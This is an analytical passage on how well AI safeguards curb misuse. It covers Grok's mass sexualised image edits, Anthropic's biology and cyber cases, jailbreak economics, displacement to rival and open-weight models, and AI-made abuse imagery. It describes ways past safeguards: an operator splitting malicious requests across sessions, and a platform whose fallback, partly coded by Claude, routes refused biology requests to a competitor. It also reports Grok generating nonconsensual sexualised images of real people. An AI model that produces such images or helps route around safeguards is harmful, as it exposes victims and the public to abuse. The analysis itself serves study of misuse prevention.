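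The plaintiffs also argue that one telephone call could have prevented the shooting. That is possible, but it depends on what the police would have found in June 2025 and what they could have done about it. OpenAI has not released the chats, so it is unclear whether ChatGPT helped with the attack, and the case is better evidence about bans than about uplift. The ban did not keep the shooter off ChatGPT or stop the attack.

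A tougher policy probably wouldn't have deterred her, because someone who is prepared to die has little reason to fear arrest. Referring attackers like this to the police is useful mainly because the police might intervene in time.

### What happened when Grok had few restrictions

The clearest test of safeguards so far concerns a different kind of harm. Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on the social network X, where users can ask it to alter photographs. After xAI introduced image editing in December 2025, users asked Grok to undress women and children in photographs or put them in bikinis, and it posted the results publicly.

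Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, explain that someone who wanted a fake sexual image used to have to find a suitable tool, obtain a photograph, generate the image in private and then post it. With Grok, one public request did all of this. Hughes and colleagues cite Grok as an example of a model that enables harm "out of the box", without specialist adaptation.

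*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) used data from a company that collects posts on X. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. Over the next nine days, Grok posted more than 4.4 million, about 14 times as many.

Three groups estimated how many of the images were sexualised. Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge whether those images were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, took a random sample and extrapolated from it. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) analysed images and requests.

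| Estimate | Images examined | Share counted | What it counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | At least 41%, or 1.8 million images | Sexualised images of women |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000 | 65%, or about 3 million images | Sexualised images of men, women or children |
| AI Forensics | Over 20,000 | 53% | People wearing very little |

These figures are more consistent than they first appear. AI Forensics judged that 81% of the images it counted showed women, or 43% of all images, close to the 41% that Conger and colleagues found. The Center for Countering Digital Hate used a broad definition that included anyone in underwear or swimwear. It also found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, from which it estimated a total of more than 23,000. Sampling error alone gives that total a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

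None of the three estimates measures how many images were made without consent. But if only a tenth of Conger and colleagues' 1.8 million images were, that would still be 180,000 in nine days. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos, hosted 43,000 at its peak in 2023. Videos and single images are not equivalent, but by volume, 180,000 images in nine days looks like large-scale misuse.

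#### After the restrictions

On 8 January X limited image generation to paying users, and the number of images fell significantly. About a week later X said that nobody could use Grok's X account to create images of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions did not cover Grok's separate app or website.

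Fontana and colleagues measured the abuse that remained between 19 February and 27 March. They collected about two million public conversations with Grok and analysed roughly 50,000 in which it had made an image. Using an AI model and human checks, they estimated that about 3% of these conversations had produced a sexualised image of a real person without consent. The abuse continued throughout the period. Nearly a quarter of the targets were private individuals.

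The fall from 41% to 3% exaggerates the improvement because the later study used a narrower definition. If the change in definition explained the entire fall, only about one in 14 of the images that Conger and colleagues counted would have met the narrower one. That seems unlikely, given how many users in January were asking Grok to undress people in real photographs, so the share probably did fall a lot. Neither percentage gives the total number of abusive images, which also depends on how many images Grok was making.

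This is a good test because the other conditions changed little in those few weeks. There is no obvious reason why X would have had far fewer users willing to humiliate someone in February than in January. The targets' photographs were still online, making the images took no more skill than before, and other "nudifying" tools existed throughout. It is therefore reasonable to credit the restrictions with some of the improvement.

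The limits probably do not deserve all the credit for the fall in images. Briefly's *Grok AI generated about 3m sexualised images this month, research says*, which summarises a newspaper report, says that requests peaked at 199,612 on 2 January, six days before the first limit. Some users may have got bored. Others may have been frightened off, since TechSpot reports that X was threatening to suspend people who made illegal images and to work with the police. X could separate these effects by publishing daily counts of requests and images. If requests stayed high while images fell, blocking was the main cause, but if both fell together, deterrence or boredom is more likely. Grok's refusals of bikini requests show that blocking caused at least part of the fall.

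The surge is harder to interpret than the fall because the new editing feature, the lack of restrictions and Musk's example all came within a few days of each other. His post may have given people the idea as well as the opportunity, which is the kind of trigger Wortley described.

The Grok episode also involved an unusually easy kind of harm. The user needed no expertise, materials or way of collecting money, so the safeguard was almost the only barrier, which is not the case for biological weapons.

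### The influenza and toxin cases

Anthropic has described several cases in which working scientists used Claude for biology that could serve either medicine or weapons. It does not allege that any of them intended harm. The cases are useful mainly as evidence of which requests Anthropic's classifiers stop.

In May 2026 Anthropic discovered that a researcher outside the United States was using Claude to plan work on how highly pathogenic bird flu adapts to mammals. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Anthropic's classifiers block requests for help making potential pandemic viruses more dangerous. The company says this is why all the exchanges took place on Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which belong to its weakest class of models. It estimates that these models gave limited help, mostly clerical support with data analysis and study design.

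The classifiers seem to have reduced the quality of Claude's help, though they did not stop the research. This is decent evidence that blocking can limit uplift even when it neither removes nor deters the user. The size of the reduction is less certain, because Anthropic is judging its own safeguards and nobody saw how the same researcher would have done with a stronger model. The researcher also seems to have had access to a laboratory and virus samples, and could have done much of the work without Claude.

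Two researchers working on toxins met little resistance. One used Claude to catalogue venom molecules and develop a system for optimising them. The stated aim was to find painkillers and other medicines, but some of the molecules could also have been a starting point for paralysing agents. The other researcher redesigned toxins for a national research programme and asked Claude to describe them vaguely in progress reports.

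Anthropic says its classifier let most of this work through by design. The classifier is meant to keep novices from information about known biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. These researchers were experts working on new compounds that might become either medicines or poisons. Anthropic eventually banned them for using Claude from countries where it does not offer its services, not for their work on toxins.

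A stricter classifier would have blocked a lot of legitimate science. If a million people asked advanced biology questions and ten of them intended harm, a classifier that flagged 95% of the dangerous users and 1% of the others would flag nine or ten dangerous people and about 10,000 harmless ones. Human investigators also struggle to judge intent. The Next Web reports that Anthropic investigated a project to alter the chikungunya virus at a military institute and still did not know whether anyone meant to make a weapon. The company concludes that it can safely offer its most advanced biological abilities only to verified users.

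The classifiers explain little of the absence of AI-aided biological attacks in earlier years. In 2025 Anthropic considered its models too weak to need such strict safeguards. Safeguards may be preventing more attacks now that the models are more capable.

### No malicious hacking found on Fable or Mythos

Safeguards could explain why Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its strongest models, Claude Fable and Mythos. The company notes that Mythos's safeguards greatly reduce its ability to carry out harmful cyber tasks. If attackers tried these models and gave up, or did not try because they expected refusals, then safeguards are a large part of the reason Anthropic found no such activity.

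Restricted access is another explanation, at least for Mythos, which is not open to the general public. Keeping a model from most customers is also a precaution, but its success doesn't show whether classifiers would stop attackers who had access. This protection may end as soon as the company or a competitor releases an equally capable model more widely.

Mythos was also new, since Anthropic announced Mythos Preview only in April 2026, several months into the period its September report covers. Criminals need time to test a model and build software around it, and investigators then need time to catch them. Some attackers may also not have needed a stronger model, since Anthropic's other models were already doing nearly all the work in some of the ShinyHunters operations.

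Finally, Anthropic found no malicious activity, but it may have missed some, because the attackers with the most use for its strongest models are probably also the best at hiding.

The more widely people used Fable and Mythos, the more surprising it is to find no cases on them. Suppose Anthropic investigated 50 cyber operations, each using one model, and attackers chose models in the same proportions as everyone else. If Fable and Mythos accounted for 2% of all use, the chance of finding no cases on them would be 36% (0.98⁵⁰), even with no special safeguards. If they accounted for 20%, the chance would be about one in 70,000, so something must have kept attackers away.

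Anthropic found one exception outside hacking, a case of illicit distillation (copying) involving one of its strongest models. The model was presumably Fable, because the company saw no such attempts against Mythos. If so, at least some people willing to break the rules could access Fable, so lack of access cannot fully explain why Anthropic found no hackers using it. Safeguards are therefore a somewhat better explanation for Fable than for Mythos, though novelty and missed cases remain possible explanations for both. Figures for blocked cyber requests on each model, and for misuse per million users since its release, would help settle the question more than another report of no cases.

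### Does it matter that people get past safeguards?

Critics reasonably object that safeguards cannot explain much of why large-scale misuse is rare if people regularly get past them. The Yemeni rocket group got enough help to keep working despite many refusals, and AISI reported in December 2025 that it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested.

But AISI also found that some safeguards were getting much harder to beat. The time its experts needed to find a widely applicable way past the safeguards against biological misuse rose about 40-fold between two generations of models, from minutes to several hours. AISI ran the Zero Energy tests of 2026 with the safeguards against hacking turned off, so those tests do not show how strong these safeguards have become.

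Several hours of expert work could be a serious obstacle or a trivial one, depending on how long the rest of the attack takes. Righetti's rule is that each doubling of effort halves the number of would-be attackers, so adding eight hours to a 1,000-hour weapons project would put off fewer than 1% of the people willing to attempt it. The same eight hours would put off nearly everyone who wants a humiliating picture and expects it to take a minute. Applying the rule to the picture is a stretch because it concerns much longer projects, but a fixed delay surely deters more people when the task is short, as the German helmet law suggests.

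The time an expert needs is also a poor guide to how long a beginner would take, because most beginners would need much longer and many would never succeed. But once somebody publishes a working method, others can copy it in minutes until the provider fixes the problem. Forum users complain about how quickly such methods stop working, which suggests that providers often do fix it.

Blocking works better when failed attempts can lead to removal. Suppose a safeguard stops 90% of attempts, independently of one another. The chance of succeeding at least once is 10% with one attempt and rises to 88% with 20. Now suppose that each blocked attempt also carries a 10% risk of a permanent ban. Someone who keeps trying until they succeed or are banned has a 53% chance of success. If the risk of a ban is 50%, that chance falls to 18%, even though the safeguard still blocks 90% of attempts.

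This calculation assumes that a ban ends the attempt. If the person can open a new account in five minutes, the ban only delays them, and they will eventually succeed if they keep trying. That delay may stop a bored teenager, but it is unlikely to stop a state espionage group, which can pay people to keep trying.

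## Displacement: where blocked attackers go

People blocked by a safeguard can go somewhere else instead of continuing to fight it. Criminologists call this displacement and classify it by what the offender changes: the place, the time, the target, the method or the type of offence. Someone misusing AI can change any of these by moving to another provider's model, waiting for a new jailbreak, picking a victim who is easier to fool, asking in a different way, or giving up on malware and selling fake nude images instead.

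Anthropic describes an Iranian operator who changed methods while building tools to spy on people in Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but its safeguards worked less consistently once the operator split the work into small pieces and spread them across later sessions.

Displacement occurs when a safeguard pushes an attacker to another tool, as when a fraudster turns to a phishing kit after losing a ChatGPT account. The safeguard has still achieved something if the kit works less well than ChatGPT did. Displacement is easy to confuse with the use of a substitute. A fraudster who uses the same kit because it has always worked never wanted a model, so a model's safeguards make no difference to them.

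### How often ordinary crime moves

*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) tested whether blocked crime moves elsewhere by reviewing 102 evaluations of projects that made particular crimes harder to commit. The evaluators had checked for side effects 572 times in total. They found displacement in 26% of these checks. In 27% they found a diffusion of benefits, in which crime also fell among places or targets that the project had not protected. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* gives the results by type.

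| What might change | Checks | Found displacement | Found diffusion of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All | 572 | 26% | 27% |

The percentages are the share of checks that found any displacement, so they do not mean that 26% of the blocked crimes moved. In the thirteen studies with enough data to compare amounts, where crime moved to nearby areas, the increase there tended to be smaller than the reduction from the project.

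The overall result is less reassuring without the geographic checks, which make up nearly half of the total and account for 100 of the 152 findings of diffusion. In the other 300 checks, evaluators found displacement 28% of the time and diffusion only 17% of the time. Switching from one AI model to another is most like a change of method, which evaluators looked for in only 49 checks.

Some displacement also goes unseen. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing notes that offenders may move to another jurisdiction or to a crime that is harder to detect, such as internet fraud. The true displacement rate could therefore be higher than 26%.

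### Why software could be different

According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, displacement depends mainly on how motivated the offenders are, how well they know the alternatives, and whether other opportunities are close by. All three factors suggest more displacement between AI models than between streets. A burglar who moves to an unfamiliar district has to learn who is at home and how to get away, whereas someone who can write a request in plain English already knows how to use any chatbot. Another provider's website is as close as the first one's. The most dangerous users are probably also among the most motivated, and career criminals and people who offend for money are more likely than others to switch.

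A lot of misuse is casual, and even people who offend for money do not always switch to something else when blocked. New identification procedures in Sweden greatly reduced cheque fraud, and researchers found no sign that the other crimes they examined had risen in its place. Identity checks on AI accounts are a similar obstacle, but a fraudster blocked from one model can continue the same fraud with another, which is easier than taking up a new crime.

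The benefits of one provider's safeguards could also spread to other providers, because offenders often do not know how far a new protection reaches and may overestimate it. Anthropic shares some of its findings with other AI companies, so a person it bans has some reason to fear that those companies are watching too.

The review is therefore a reasonable guide to how bored teenagers and curious beginners will behave, but a poor one for organised groups, because finding another model is a routine part of their work.

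### What a block achieves after people switch

The benefit of a safeguard depends on how many blocked people switch and on how well their fallback works:

harm prevented = blocked attempts × (1 − d × r)

Here d is the share of blocked people who switch to another tool, and r is how effective that tool is compared with the model they were blocked from using. Suppose a provider blocks 100 people, and 60 of them switch to a tool that is half as effective. Those 60 do as much harm as 30 people would have done with the original model, so the safeguard still prevents 70% of the harm.

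| Effectiveness of the fallback (r) | Harm prevented if 60% switch | Harm prevented if 90% switch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 88% | 82% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 55% |
| 0.9 | 46% | 19% |
| 1 | 40% | 10% |

As r approaches 1, the safeguard prevents only the harm that the people who give up would have done. If everyone switches to an equally good tool, it prevents nothing. If 60% of blocked people switch to a tool twice as good as the one they lost and the rest give up, the total harm from the blocked group rises by 20%.

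In practice d and r tend to rise together, because a better fallback attracts more people. If r rose from 0.5 to 0.9, the share who switch might also rise from 60% to 90%, and the harm prevented would then fall from 70% to 19%. The formula leaves out the additional harm prevented when people who were never blocked also give up, which is called diffusion of benefits.

The value of r also depends on the task. A weaker model may write a scam message as well as the best one does, but be useless for a job that only the best model can do.

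### A platform that switched for its users

In May 2026 Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for the chikungunya project mentioned earlier. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to AI models. Many were virologists with links to civilian or military institutions, in countries where Anthropic does not offer its services. The platform's developers knew that refusals bothered these customers, so they built a fallback that used a competitor's model for requests Claude would refuse.

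Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to shut down the networks that had disguised where the traffic came from. The operator regained access within days. Within weeks, the developers were working on the platform through ordinary subscriptions under new identities and had extended the fallback. They wrote a test that failed if a biology request of the kind Claude normally rejects reached Claude. Claude wrote much of this code, which the developers had described to it as a fix for excessive refusals.

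For these customers d was probably close to 1, and some may not have noticed the switch. A burglar has to find each new target himself, but here one developer did the work once and dozens of scientists could switch without any effort. The value of r is unknown because Anthropic does not say how good the competitor's model was. The case is therefore strong evidence that users can get around one provider's refusals, but weak evidence about how much danger resulted.

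Providers have more control when users switch between models from the same company. For example, the bird flu researcher described earlier ended up with Anthropic's weakest models, which kept r low.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight models are the most important fallback, because developers cannot recall them after release and users can remove their safeguards.

In late 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind publicly available hosted models in general ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) checked when a hosted model had first reached the score of each leading open-weight model. On 3 December, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Earlier in the year, the research group Epoch AI had found an average gap of four months.

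The gap in hacking ability seems to be wider. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, matched a four-month-old Claude model on short tasks but only a seven-month-old one on long simulated attacks. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, reached a similar conclusion about GLM-5.2. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put its successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind.

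AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) finds that the gap has broadly held since July. Kimi did about as well as Mythos 5, which dates from June, on three new simulated networks, though neither model completed AISI's hardest one. Judging by these three networks, restricting access to Mythos 5 kept this level of hacking ability from the public for only about five months, until Kimi's weights came out in November.

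A six-month lag matters little if the models of six months ago could already do the job. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the group's findings, includes a test in which GLM-5.3 used security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. For that task, an attacker would lose little by giving up a hosted model.

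Safeguards on open-weight models add little difficulty for attackers. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but AISI also found that safeguards barely interfered with its tests of earlier open-weight models.

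Hosted models may be helping these fallbacks improve. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot, which makes Kimi, secretly passed some of its customers' requests to Claude and used the answers to train its own models. A model trained this way can pick up some of Claude's abilities without its safeguards. It is unclear how much of Kimi's progress came from this, but if it was a lot, providers could slow Kimi's improvement by making their own models harder to copy.

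### Why hackers still preferred hosted models

In July 2026, most attackers had apparently not moved to open-weight models, although these were nearly as good as closed models and could be used without monitoring. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* cites Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, who said that hackers were still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT because open models required a lot of technical expertise and computing power. This is one analyst's judgement, and open-weight models have improved since then, but it suggests that switching was harder than the small gap in test scores implied.

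Attackers willing to use a hosted copy of an open-weight model could afford it. AISI calculated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with the Claude models it tested, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the weaker DeepSeek V4-Pro. But those estimates use the advertised prices of the developers' own services, where the developers can still monitor their customers. Attackers who want privacy have to set up and run the model themselves or trust somebody else to do it.

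In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe expects a black market to solve this problem by selling access to open-weight models, much as criminals already sell malware and stolen logins. The article is an opinion piece, but the prediction is plausible. Axios reported that underground marketplaces were already selling jailbroken and custom models. Earlier criminal chatbots disappointed their buyers, but a seller could now offer a much better model. Customers would still have to trust a criminal with a record of their plans.

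For some kinds of misuse, attackers may not need a large model. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, used historical cases to estimate the computing power needed for disinformation, targeted phishing, voice cloning and fake images. Nearly all the campaigns could run on consumer hardware, and ten older data-centre chips, which cost a few thousand dollars in total on eBay, would be enough for even the highest estimates. A lack of computing power would therefore not stop such campaigns. However, Puri assumed that small models were good enough for these jobs and simulated only their computing needs, so the results do not show that the campaigns would succeed.

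### Abuse imagery made on offenders' own computers

Open-weight models are already good enough to produce child sexual abuse imagery. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material and works to get it removed, describes open-source models as "the tool of choice" for offenders who generate it (*Harm without limits*, 2026). These models run on the offender's own computer, where no provider can refuse a request or report it. In December 2025 analysts examined one dark web forum that offered 202 custom models, some trained to imitate known victims.

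The IWF identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated abuse images and videos in 2025. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports a 14% increase over 2024. The number of videos rose much faster, from 13 to 3,443. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* notes that open-source video models became much more available that year. It also notes that the IWF's totals depend on where analysts look and what the public reports.

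If the totals include all the videos, the number of still images fell from about 7,000 to about 4,600. Offenders may have moved from images to video, or analysts may have spent more of their time on video. AI-generated material is still a small share of the abuse imagery the IWF handles, but much of it circulates privately, where analysts cannot see it.

Some dark web forums tell members not to use hosted models such as xAI's Grok Imagine, and a few ban people who try, because they fear that a provider could identify members. These offenders chose local models partly because providers can monitor hosted ones, but this is not quite displacement, since no provider had to block them. Deterrence seems to work very well at keeping them off hosted models, but it prevents very little abuse imagery because local models meet their needs. Many of the people who used Grok to undress strangers in images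 wanted a quick picture in a public thread, and a model they had to install at home would have been a much worse substitute.

### What one provider can achieve alone

A provider acting alone can stop attackers who will not bother to switch providers and leave others with a worse tool. It can also delay the spread of a new ability. Fasano and colleagues report that defenders with early access to Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. GLM-5.3, which they consider similarly capable of building attacks, arrived about five months after Mythos Preview.

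People determined enough to switch models can turn to the least protected one that is widely available and good enough for the task. If four out of five such models refuse a request, they can still get help from the fifth.

Open-weight models are already good enough for many frauds and ordinary break-ins, but it is less clear whether they could help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic gave Claude Fable 5 stronger biological safeguards than its 2025 models had. By Raschka's measure of general ability, the open-weight model Ergo now matches Fable 5, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, also open-weight, matches the later Fable 5.1. Models with similar overall scores can differ a lot in biology, for instance if one developer left the relevant material out of its training data. But if these two models are close to Anthropic's in biology too, Anthropic's classifiers can stop only people who are unable or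 unwilling to use an open-weight model instead. The main remaining obstacles for a determined attacker would then be doing the laboratory work and getting the materials without anyone noticing.
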